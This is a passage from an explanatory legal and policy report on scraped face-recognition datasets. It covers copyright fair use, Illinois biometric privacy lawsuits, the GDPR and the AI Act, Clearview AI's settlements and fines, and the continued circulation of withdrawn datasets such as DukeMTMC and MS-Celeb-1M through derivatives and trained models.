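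- **Purpose.** People post profile pictures to show who they are, and surveillance companies use the pictures to establish who someone is. The purpose is therefore the same, although Levendowski concedes that the use may still be somewhat transformative. She adds that these companies charge for subscriptions, while most search engines are free to the public.
- **Nature.** The photographs are creative works.
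- **Amount.** The companies copy the face, which is the "heart" of a profile picture.
- **Market.** Scraping harms a market for licensing profile pictures. Levendowski argues that this market is growing because companies and researchers increasingly reject scraped photographs as training data.

Copyright also has a tactical advantage, because a company would find it hard to raise free speech as a separate defence. Scrapers often invoke freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court held in Eldred v. Ashcroft (2003) that copyright law already contains protections for speech, including fair use.

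A similar case supports the point about subscriptions. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that the search was somewhat transformative but held that giving clients so much of Fox News's programming was not fair use. Clearview likewise gives its customers the pictures themselves.

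Her argument about the heart of the work is weaker. A photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and framing, but not the shape of the subject's nose, which the photographer did not create. A company that computes a face template takes the part of the picture that the photographer has least claim to.

### The best case for fair use

The best defence of face recognition starts from the rule that copyright protects a photograph's expression but not the facts in it. A recogniser reduces the photograph to a face template. Legal scholars call this non-expressive use, because the software copies a work without communicating its expression to anyone. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticises the trial ruling in ROSS for ignoring the precedents on such uses.

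One of these precedents closely fits face matching. Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service, kept copies of students' essays and compared new essays with them. Four students sued its owner, iParadigms. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that this was fair use, even though the company was paid and kept the essays whole. The company used the essays to detect copying, a purpose unrelated to the students' reasons for writing them, and did not replace them in any market.

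Google has also won two fair use cases. In 2015, an appeals court allowed it to scan millions of library books for a search tool that showed only snippets. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court allowed it to reuse part of the Java programming interface in Android, partly because this let programmers apply their skills to a new platform. According to a review in Jotwell, Levendowski accepts that the second ruling may have made copyright suits against face surveillance less likely to succeed.

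A company that trains a recogniser, deletes the photographs and sells only the software could rely on all of this. It would have a better case than ROSS because it would not compete with photographers. Fair use is harder to argue for a company that keeps billions of profile pictures and shows them to subscribers. Levendowski's argument is persuasive there, though far from certain to win. Clearview could still answer that it shows small pictures with links to their sources, much as Google does.

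Even a good copyright claim may be worth little to the people whose selfies Clearview copied. According to Jotwell's reviewer, Levendowski concludes that infringement lawsuits could significantly deter face surveillance. The reviewer points to damages of $150,000 for each wilful infringement. But a US rights holder has to register a work before suing, and can claim such statutory damages only if they registered it before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Hardly anyone registers a profile picture, so most people could claim only their actual losses, which would be tiny, and would have to pay their own lawyers.

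Ajunwa also raises the problem that surveillance companies might respond by buying licences. Users of social networks usually keep the copyright in their photographs but grant the network broad rights to use them. Depending on its terms, a network could perhaps sell those rights to a surveillance company. This would resolve the copyright problem but leave the same faces in the company's database.

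### Text and data mining in Europe and the UK

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general fair use defence. Instead, both have exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer. Under a 2019 EU directive, universities and other research organisations may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders cannot opt out. Anyone else, including a company, may copy works for mining unless the rights holder has reserved that right, which must be done in a machine-readable form for online material. The UK exception covers only non-commercial research. It lets researchers copy works they can lawfully read, even if a contract forbids it, but they need permission to pass the copies on.

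These rules are clearer than fair use about what the university team may copy and stricter about what it may release. The team could train on the 100,000 photographs in either place, but neither exception would let it publish them. Releasing links instead would be safer. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled against a photographer whose picture LAION-5B's curators had downloaded to check it against its caption before listing the link. The court held that the research exception covered the download, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025. The directive also expressly requires anyone who handles personal data under these exceptions to comply with the GDPR.

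### Fair use and the complaint about consent

An actor who objects that nobody asked before using her face is usually not making a copyright claim, because the photographer or agency owns the picture. Lyons's point about private individuals, that fair use does not replace consent, also holds for famous people, although they may have less reason to expect to be asked.

Celebrities have little control over pictures of themselves. Photographers have sued Jennifer Lopez, Dua Lipa, Gigi Hadid and many others for posting paparazzi pictures in which they appear. A lawyer writing on Mondaq notes that many people find it strange that an actor can't stop others from profiting from an ambush photograph and may be liable for using it herself. Emily Ratajkowski, a model, fought one such case for several years over a picture she had posted on Instagram. The judge held that the picture met the very low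 standard for copyright protection and left fair use for a trial, but Ratajkowski settled in 2022 before a court could decide whether her use was fair.

Likewise, an actor in the team's dataset might infringe copyright by posting one of its 100,000 pictures of her and her colleagues, even though the team might lawfully train a face recogniser on all of them.

A copyright lawsuit over the dataset would not settle her complaint whichever side won, because none of the four fair use factors covers whether the person in the picture objects. The team could use her face for free if the agencies lost. If the agencies won, the team would have to pay them or find other pictures, and an agency could license the whole collection without telling her.

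Public access to knowledge is a reason to let people publish and discuss photographs without the subject's permission. If everyone in a news photograph could forbid its use, powerful people could suppress embarrassing pictures, and historians would struggle to write about anyone who disliked them. A defender of scraping could argue that fair use reflects a public judgement about such access, which people in photographs should not be able to veto. This argument gives much less support to measuring someone's face, and the four fair use factors do not weigh the benefits of research against the subject's interests.

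The person who objects to the scraping of a selfie usually also holds the copyright, because they took the picture. Levendowski's proposal depends on this overlap, since it lets people use their rights as photographers to protect their interests as subjects. It would not help someone whose friend took the picture. Creative Commons is right that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy, but people may reasonably use it if they have nothing better.

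#### When copyright displaces other claims

A more technical reply is that copyright law sometimes removes the photographed person's other legal claims. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright, so that states cannot create rival copyright systems. This can block claims under the right of publicity, which in many states lets people sue over commercial use of their name or likeness.

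In Maloney v. T3Media (2017), two former college basketball players sued a company, alleging that it was profiting from their likenesses without consent. The company sold copies of photographs of their team online, under a licence from the college sports association that owned the photographs. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced the players' claims, because they were objecting to the sale of the photographs themselves and the company had not put their faces on merchandise or in advertisements.

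Toney v. L'Oréal (2005) reached the opposite result. June Toney, a model, had let a hair care company use her photograph on its packaging for a limited time, but the picture stayed on the packaging after that time ended. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, allowed her claim under Illinois law, reasoning that a person's identity is not a work that copyright protects.

The reply is therefore somewhat persuasive if an actor sues because the team distributed press photographs of her, because her claim would resemble the basketball players'. If a company used her face to advertise its recogniser, her claim would be more like Toney's and would probably survive.

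Copyright law can also displace claims by the websites that host the pictures. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, that the data company Bright Data had broken the site's terms by copying and selling public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to control material whose copyright belonged to its users. Websites therefore cannot assume that courts will always enforce their terms of service against scrapers, although some courts have done so.

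Displacement is a weak answer to the complaint about consent. It can stop an actor from suing under a particular state law, but it leaves the decision about her picture with the photographer and gives no reason to think that she agreed. It also fits complaints about face templates poorly. A photographer's copyright includes the right to copy and distribute a picture but not to measure the face in it, so a state law that restricts such measurement is harder to describe as equivalent to copyright.

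## Biometric and data protection law on scraped faces

Some laws give the person in a scraped photograph a claim that does not depend on copyright. The most important in the United States is an Illinois statute. In Europe, the GDPR applies, and the EU's AI Act has banned one kind of face scraping since February 2025.

### The Illinois act

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects biometric identifiers, which include fingerprints, voiceprints and a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, so a company that only stores someone's picture is outside the act, but one that measures the face in the picture may be covered.

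Before collecting a biometric identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must then get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. It may not sell the data, even if the person agrees.

The act does not apply to most academic curators. It exempts state and local government agencies, probably including public universities. It also exempts financial institutions, and several federal judges have dismissed claims against private universities under that exemption because the universities handle student loans.

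A person who wins a claim under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The act is therefore much more useful than copyright to someone with an unregistered selfie, who could usually claim only tiny losses under copyright law.

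#### The 2024 amendment

In 2023 the same court held that a new claim arises every time a company scans someone. The case concerned a restaurant worker who scanned her fingerprint to use her employer's computers. The employer said damages for all its workers could exceed $17 billion. The court suggested that legislators review the issue, and in August 2024 they limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

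In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026), the Seventh Circuit held that the limit also applies to cases that were pending when it became law. One plaintiff, a truck driver, said a railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. He can now recover at most $5,000 for those scans, instead of $7.5 million. Brennan added that damages appear to be discretionary, so a judge could award less.

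The amendment matters for face datasets because curators collect many pictures of each person. If a company made templates from 100 photographs of each of 1,000 actors, copyright damages could start at $75 million, because they are counted per photograph. Under the Illinois act, it could owe at most $5 million for collecting the templates, and that much only if all the actors could sue under the act.

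The limit on damages for disclosure is looser because it applies separately to each recipient. A curator who gave templates to 50 laboratories might owe each person 50 separate awards of damages. Most curators release pictures rather than templates, but IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset included facial measurements.

### When a template counts as a scan

Google, Shutterfly and Facebook argued that the exclusion for photographs also covers data computed from them. Judges rejected this argument in 2016 and 2017 because a company can scan a face from a picture as well as in person.

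A harder question is whether the data must be able to identify someone. In the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of users who had the tagging feature switched on, which did not include Zellmer. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'* quotes the court's conclusion that "on the record before us" face signatures cannot identify anyone, so the act does not cover them.

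The appeals court accepted that the consent rule protects people who have never used a company's service. According to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Holds Face Signatures Used for Photo Tag Suggestions*, the trial judge had thought this unworkable because Facebook could not ask everyone in its users' photographs. The appeals court found nothing in the act's wording that exempted Facebook. This helps people in scraped photographs, who have usually had no dealings with the scraper.

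The ruling on face signatures is less useful to a developer who trains on a dataset like VGG Face or FaceScrub. These datasets label faces with people's names, so a template computed from a picture could help find that person elsewhere. Judges have also let cases continue where identification seems possible. *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit* (Wood, 2026) reports that a customer's suit against the cosmetics company could proceed because she plausibly alleged that its face scans could identify people.

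#### Templates on phones

A company is also liable under the act only if it controls the data. Samsung's Gallery app computes face templates to group pictures of the same person. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit dismissed a suit over the app, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (FindLaw), because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the templates left their phones. The court compared Samsung to the maker of an optical drawing aid, who does not possess the portraits customers draw with it. It assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric data.

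Apple's Photos app works in a similar way, but Apple syncs encrypted data to its own servers. On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused to end a class action over the app. She held that encryption does not stop Apple from controlling the data on its servers, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). Nobody disputes that Apple never got written consent, but Apple argues that it neither collects nor possesses biometric data.

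The judge did not find Apple liable. She left open whether its templates are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls those that stay on users' devices. She dismissed the claim over cropped pictures of faces.

AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) describes the lawsuit as a $32.5 billion case. That figure equals 6.5 million awards of $5,000, the rate for intentional or reckless violations, so it is closer to a maximum than a forecast.

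Control is rarely hard to prove against scrapers, because they keep the pictures on their own computers. The Samsung ruling mainly protects companies that sell people tools for organising their own photographs.

### The GDPR's rule on biometric data

Under the GDPR, a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data even if nobody measures the face. It becomes biometric data when someone processes it by technical means that allow the person to be uniquely identified. Processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An organisation relying on an exception also needs one of the ordinary legal bases for processing personal data.

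A developer could argue that training a recogniser is not the same as identifying the people in the training set. This argument is reasonable for pictures without names or other identity labels, but less convincing for a set like VGG Face, where the developer uses the names to teach the system to tell those people apart.

#### Data a person has manifestly made public

One exception, which Haffar and colleagues relied on for their celebrity dataset, covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice read this exception narrowly, holding that social network users make data public in this sense only if they have clearly chosen, with full knowledge, to open it to an unlimited number of people.

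An actor may meet that test if she posts a selfie on a public account, but not if only a photographer has published her picture. Even with the selfie, she could argue that she published a picture and not the measurements of her face.

A person can complain to a regulator for free or sue for compensation. Unlike in Illinois, a person who sues has to show some damage, which can include distress. The law also sets no fixed sum per person, so lawyers have less reason to bring a case for a few people in a dataset.

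### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

The AI Act bans selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security camera footage. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the ban, and the act gives people in the pictures no right to damages.

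Many training sets fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of faces to build facial recognition databases. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said that the ban does not cover face images collected to train or test a model if nobody is identified, or pictures used to train a generator of fictitious faces. The ban also does not apply if the scraper looks only for particular people or a predefined group, because that scraping is targeted.

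On that reading, the ban would probably not cover the method behind VGG Face, because its curators searched for people on a list. Even the 100,000 names behind MS-Celeb-1M could count as a predefined group. This seems a poor result, because listing people by name makes them easier to recognise. The guidelines do not bind courts, which could read "untargeted" more broadly.

The AI Act's ban on scraping faces makes more sense as a rule about search tools than about training data. It targets companies that collect faces indiscriminately so that customers can look up strangers, and the GDPR still applies to the datasets it doesn't cover. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that postponed many of the Act's other duties but left the ban unchanged.

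### Clearview AI

Clearview AI built the kind of database the ban describes. Its software copied pictures from social networks, news sites and the payment app Venmo, and computed a template for each face. National Law Review's *First BIPA Litigation Class Members Receive Equity Clearview AI* puts the collection at more than 60 billion images. The company was little known until January 2020, when the *New York Times* reported on it and people began to sue.

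#### The free-speech defence

Clearview argued that the US Constitution protects its right to collect and analyse public photographs, much as it protects a search engine. An Illinois state judge refused to dismiss a case on this ground in 2021, and a federal judge did the same in 2022. Both judges accepted that Clearview's work involved some speech, but thought the state could still require consent for measuring faces.

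Clearview's argument has some force, because anyone may look at a public photograph and say whom they recognise, and a broad consent rule could hinder journalists who use software to do the same. But the act restricts the step that lets a customer find one stranger among billions of pictures, and still allows Clearview to show and discuss the photographs. Neither judge ruled after a trial, so the defence has not been fully tested.

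#### The US settlements

In 2022, Clearview settled the state case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to stop selling database access to most private businesses, but it could still sell to police outside Illinois.

Lawyers in the federal class action against Clearview struggled to find money for a settlement. According to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, the class included virtually anyone whose face had been online, and the company was a start-up that might go bankrupt. The lawyers agreed on a 23% stake in Clearview, which would pay out if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. The stake was worth about $52 million at Clearview's early 2024 valuation. If ten million people had claimed equal shares, each would have received about $5.

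A federal judge approved the Clearview AI deal in March 2025. Two class members appealed, and a group of states supported them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states called the deal unfair because Clearview could keep using class members' biometric data.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval in July 2026, but for a different reason. The deal gave more to people in certain states, whose laws are stronger, than to everyone else. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), this could be justified, but nobody representing the people who would get less had endorsed it. The court saw no inherent problem with paying in shares or letting Clearview carry on. A new deal could therefore look much like the old one, as long as someone bargains separately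 for the people who would get less.

#### European fines

European regulators acted faster and imposed much larger penalties on paper.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview add up to about €96 million. Clearview says that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. The GDPR does cover foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, but regulators have struggled to collect anything because they cannot easily seize money from a company with no assets there. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest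 if they travelled to Europe.

In 2023 a tribunal overturned the British fine against Clearview because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities lie outside the UK's data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely agreed with the regulator. The Upper Tribunal held that a private company is not exempt from the law merely because it serves foreign governments, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK.

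The Upper Tribunal decided that the regulator had the power to act, but did not decide whether the fine was right. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections. The ruling will probably matter more to companies with British assets than to Clearview, which could lose the case and still not pay the fine.

### Claims that failed on location

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, which makes it hard to use against a developer elsewhere. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose Flickr photographs were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset from it. In 2020 a judge let most of the case against IBM continue. The act excludes photographs, but the dataset also contained facial measurements, so the exclusion did not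 end the case.

In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft without a trial in the cases against them. People working for the companies had downloaded the dataset outside Illinois, looked at it and decided that it did not suit their projects. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their photographs there, but the judge held that this was not enough for Illinois law to apply.

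The two men lost even though they could prove that they were in the dataset and that both companies had downloaded it, which is more than most people in scraped photographs could prove. A company could therefore reduce its risk by keeping the work and the servers out of Illinois, but this does not help if its users are there. Amazon also faces a class action over a feature that lets shoppers try on lipstick and glasses virtually. It argued that each user's location would have to be determined individually, but Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Shed Class Status in Virtual Try-On Privacy Suit* (2025) reports that the Seventh Circuit let the class stand.

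#### OkCupid and Clarifai

The AI company Clarifai built a face database with photographs from the dating site OkCupid, some of whose founders had invested in Clarifai. An OkCupid user sued Clarifai in Illinois, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2021 because the New York company had too few links to Illinois.

In March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, of violating OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC alleged that in 2014 they gave an outside company nearly three million users' photographs, along with location and other data. Earlier reporting had identified the recipient as Clarifai. The companies settled, so no court has tested the allegations. The settlement forbids them from misleading users about data sharing and includes no fine.

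The FTC could act for users across the country, but its case depended on OkCupid having broken a promise in its privacy policy. If the policy had clearly allowed the sharing, the case would have been much weaker, even though few users would have read the policy.

### Proving that a photograph was used

In September 2026 two fathers and their children, from Illinois and California, sued Meta in a proposed class action. They allege that Meta took face data from children's Facebook and Instagram photographs to develop face recognition for its smart glasses, and used the photographs to train its image generators. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* describes a feature called NameTag, which can turn faces seen through the glasses into templates and compare them with others on the user's phone. According to *Wired*, Meta had put the feature in its app but had not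 switched it on.

Meta says that the suit is without merit and misrepresents its work. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photographs and that having a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the Illinois act.

The argument about proof is legally strong because people can sue only over their own data. It is less attractive as policy because Meta knows which photographs it used and the plaintiffs don't. In the Samsung case, the Seventh Circuit recognised this imbalance but still required plaintiffs to make a plausible case before they could demand internal records. Meta has said it trained its Emu image generator on public Facebook and Instagram photographs, which makes it more likely that any given public picture was included but does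 not show that Meta computed a template from it.

Testing a finished face recogniser is unlikely to show whether a particular person was in its training data. In Dulhanty and Wong's experiment, a recogniser found the right picture in 79.7% of trials for people in its training data and 75.7% for other people. If someone has an even chance of being in the training data, one successful match raises that chance only to about 51% (0.797 / (0.797 + 0.757)).

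People can more easily find out whether they are in a dataset if it is public, because they can search it for their name or the web address of their photograph. Curators who publish their data are therefore more exposed to claims than companies that keep theirs secret, which gives companies a reason not to publish.

#### The financial exemption

Meta's other argument could affect far more people. The exemption in the Illinois General Assembly's act also covers companies affiliated with a financial institution, as long as a federal financial privacy law applies. Read literally, this may cover a technology company that owns a payments business. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the exemption beyond banks, holding that a company supplying voice identification to a financial firm was exempt (Illinois State Bar Association, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, 2026).

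That company was working for a financial firm, but Meta's face recognition has nothing to do with payments. Legislators wrote the act with grocery stores and school cafeterias in mind, and probably didn't mean to exempt a social network. But courts usually start from the wording, so the argument could succeed. Other large technology companies with payments subsidiaries could then use it too.

Meta has previously settled two lawsuits over face data, an Illinois class action for $650 million and a suit by Texas for $1.4 billion, according to AV Club.

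#### Selfies uploaded to Grok

Inclusion is much easier to prove when people upload their own pictures. In October 2026 Cesar Padilla, an Illinois resident, sued over SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok. According to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026), he alleges that he uploaded selfies and asked for images such as a professional headshot, and that Grok collected and kept his faceprint without written consent. The main dispute is likely to be whether editing a selfie involves scanning face geometry.

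Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes a suit in which consumers accuse Meta of storing private videos from its glasses to train AI. The consumers have added claims for bystanders, many of whom may not know they were recorded.

### Who measured the face

If the nurse in the newspaper photograph lived in Illinois, she would face most of these problems. The university team is easy to find because its dataset is public, but cropping her picture and adding her name may not count as scanning her face. The judge in the Apple case dismissed the claim over cropped faces, and according to Rijo, the cropping software did not map the face's coordinates. If the team also used a recognition model to remove wrongly labelled pictures, it probably computed a template of her face, but the university may be exempt.

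The company that trained on the dataset is a better defendant. It computed templates of her face many times during training, and it had her name. But she would have to discover that it used the dataset, and she found out only because a reporter called her. She would also have to show that enough of the work took place in Illinois.

When a university team in the EU uses a scraped photograph of someone who is also in the EU, the GDPR covers the photograph itself, so that person does not have to prove that anyone computed a face template from it. They can ask the team for a copy of their data, object to its use and request erasure, although the research exceptions might allow the team to refuse.

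## Withdrawing a dataset and deleting what was built from it

A curator who agrees to erase a photograph can delete only their own copy. By then, other people may have trained a model on the photograph or included it in a derivative dataset, one made by cleaning, cropping, relabelling or merging earlier datasets. The aftermath of withdrawal is unusually well documented for DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which their curators withdrew in 2019.

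### One person's request

DukeMTMC contains more than 14 hours of surveillance video recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014, according to Exposing.ai's *Duke MTMC Dataset*. Its curators wanted to test software that follows people from one camera to another. One of them, the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi, later wrote in a letter to the student newspaper (Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019) that his team had put posters at every entrance to the recording area with an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody got in touch.

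This is weak evidence that nobody minded. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) notes that some passers-by may not have seen the posters or understood what they meant. Students happy to help a Duke research project may also not have expected researchers in China and Australia to use the footage.

A removal request made in 2014 could have kept someone out of the dataset, because the team did not release the videos until 2016. By 2018, a request could have changed only the copy on Duke's website. The team had not asked users to register, so it could not have told them to delete someone's footage, which Sony can do with FHIBE.

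### Removing the official copy

Both datasets were taken down between April and June 2019 (accounts differ on the month), after Harvey and the *Financial Times* reported who was using them. The users included companies linked to mass surveillance and, for MS-Celeb-1M, researchers at a Chinese military university.

Tomasi apologised for departing from his ethics board's guidance. His team had recorded outdoors instead of indoors and had released the data without protections. He wrote that the board was not to blame, because he had failed to consult it at critical points.

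Microsoft admitted no mistake. It told the *Financial Times* that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had since left (Fortune, 2019). It also said that the research challenge was over. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) nevertheless treats the removal as a response to criticism. The removal came days after a second critical report, and curators do not usually delete a dataset just because a contest has ended.

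The stated reason matters because a withdrawal can persuade researchers to stop using the copies they already have, as well as stop downloads from the official site. Neither Microsoft nor the Duke team asked researchers to stop using their copies. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, while the dataset's own page disappeared. The curators of Tiny Images, a collection withdrawn over offensive labels and a lack of consent, did better by asking people to stop using it and delete their copies.

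Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts asking where to get DukeMTMC or MS-Celeb-1M after the datasets were withdrawn. One was from a student who needed DukeMTMC for a thesis because other work on the topic relied on it. Another poster mentioned the privacy investigation and asked for a download anyway.

The licences disappeared along with the websites. MS-Celeb-1M's licence forbade passing on the dataset or anything derived from it, but Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in a web archive. Someone who came across a copy of the pictures might never have learned of this restriction.

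### How much use continued

Peng and colleagues studied papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) or their derivatives. They collected the papers from an academic search engine and sampled them for each dataset, taking about a fifth for the two withdrawn datasets. Peng went through 946 papers and recorded which dataset or model each had used. The table shows the uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

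| Uses in the sample, 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaling up from a one-fifth sample gives an estimate of about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in a single year. Some of the research was probably under way before the datasets were withdrawn, so the figures don't show how many people knowingly ignored the withdrawals. They also leave out companies that use a dataset without publishing anything.

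In an earlier study, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after the dataset was taken down. At least 116 of them used derivatives. Many appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences, so reviewers as well as authors had accepted the use.

### Copies and derivative datasets

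Withdrawing the original DukeMTMC videos largely worked, since Peng and colleagues found no site that still offered them. But 63 of the 73 uses in 2020 involved DukeMTMC-ReID. Other researchers had made this dataset by cropping pictures of individual people from the footage, apparently without manual work, to test "person re-identification", which in computer vision means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. Tomasi wrote that his team studied motion and had no interest in anyone's identity. DukeMTMC-ReID kept the pictures in circulation and made them more useful for surveillance.

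The Duke team had little power to stop this. It had released the videos under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone adapt and share them for non-commercial purposes, and taking down the website did not revoke that permission.

MS-Celeb-1M had a much stricter licence, but it made little practical difference. According to *Microsoft Celeb*, the dataset reappeared on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents in June 2019, and people had downloaded it 44 times by 10 June. That October, a face recognition competition offered entrants a 25-gigabyte file of faces cropped from it, with prize money from Huawei and another company. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used the dataset, and the project released a smaller version of it. This gave outsiders little reason to treat the data as off limits.

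Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, counting each family of trained models as one. Twenty-one of them made a new application possible. One added masks to the faces in LFW so that developers could work on recognising people wearing masks during the pandemic. Seven added labels for traits such as gender or race.

A curator who wanted to withdraw a dataset and all its derivatives would first have to find them, and no register of derivatives exists. The curators of LFW and DukeMTMC kept lists on their websites, but these were far from complete. Peng and colleagues also kept finding derivatives missing from their own list.

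### Trained models

Nearly half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 were through models already trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that had released such models, 20 of which still offered them. These models would still work if every copy of the photographs were deleted.

The conditions on the data mostly did not carry over to the models. MS-Celeb-1M was for non-commercial research only, but just three of the 21 repositories included that restriction. Nine had licences that allowed commercial use, and nine had no licence at all.

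Developers were unsure whether they could legally sell products built on models whose training data had a non-commercial licence. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions of the question. One developer replied that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to the models, because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did. A representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, passed on its lawyers' view that a model might be far enough removed from the data for commercial use, but could give no official answer. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but it does point to a large loophole, since a company that isn't allowed to train on a dataset can get much the same benefit by downloading a model from someone who did.

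In December 2022, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*) found four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M, eight that used MegaFace and two that used DukeMTMC. They compared the four MS-Celeb-1M projects with the 21 found earlier and concluded that such use is falling.

The comparison is unreliable because the two teams searched differently. Chen and colleagues typed each dataset's name and "GitHub" into Google, while Peng and colleagues looked for the names of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. A project can use one of those models without mentioning the dataset. Chen and colleagues' other figures better show how little attention developers paid to licences. They examined 70 projects that stated both their own licence and the data they used. In 31 of these, the project's licence allowed commercial use but the dataset's did not, and only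 ten projects had licences clearly compatible with those of their data.

### Deleting models and unlearning data

Regulators can order a company to delete a model as well as the data behind it. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 in its case against Everalbum, which had to delete face recognition models it had trained on pictures from users of its photo storage app. If the company had deleted only the pictures, it could have kept most of what it had gained from them.

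Ordering deletion works best when one company holds both the data and the model. It would have been much less effective for MS-Celeb-1M, because an order against Microsoft would not bind the owners of 21 repositories or everyone who had downloaded a model from them.

Deleting a whole model is a drastic response to one person's objection. Machine unlearning is an alternative that aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. But retraining requires the rest of the dataset, so developers who expect such requests have a reason to keep everyone else's data. Someone who downloaded only the finished model cannot retrain it this way.

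A developer could instead adjust the existing model to remove the data's influence. This is cheaper than training a new model, but it is harder to verify that the influence is gone. One partial test is membership inference, an attack that tries to identify which records a model was trained on, and which could often do so for a classifier trained on hospital notes. If the attack did no better than guessing after the adjustment, that would be some evidence that the removal had worked, though a stronger attack might still find traces of the data.

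Testing whether a face recogniser had unlearned someone's photos would be especially hard. In Dulhanty and Wong's experiment, the model's success rate was only about four percentage points higher for people in its training data than for other people. Some faces are also easier to recognise than others, so even perfect unlearning might change one person's results too little to detect.

### Published results

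Researchers find it hard to give up a dataset that has become a standard test, because they can compare a new system with older ones only on the same pictures. Papers with the old scores stay in print, and some published documents also show faces from the dataset. Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) describes a 2018 Chinese patent whose figures include pictures from MegaFace, and the dataset's curators cannot withdraw a published patent.

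LFW's curators kept their dataset online but in 2019 added a warning against using it to conclude that a system is suitable for any commercial purpose. By then, companies had become its main users. Commercial systems produced 41 of the 49 results added to its website after 2016, compared with three of the 38 added before 2014. Peng and colleagues found four companies advertising their LFW scores. The warning has no legal force, and customers who read these advertisements may never see it.

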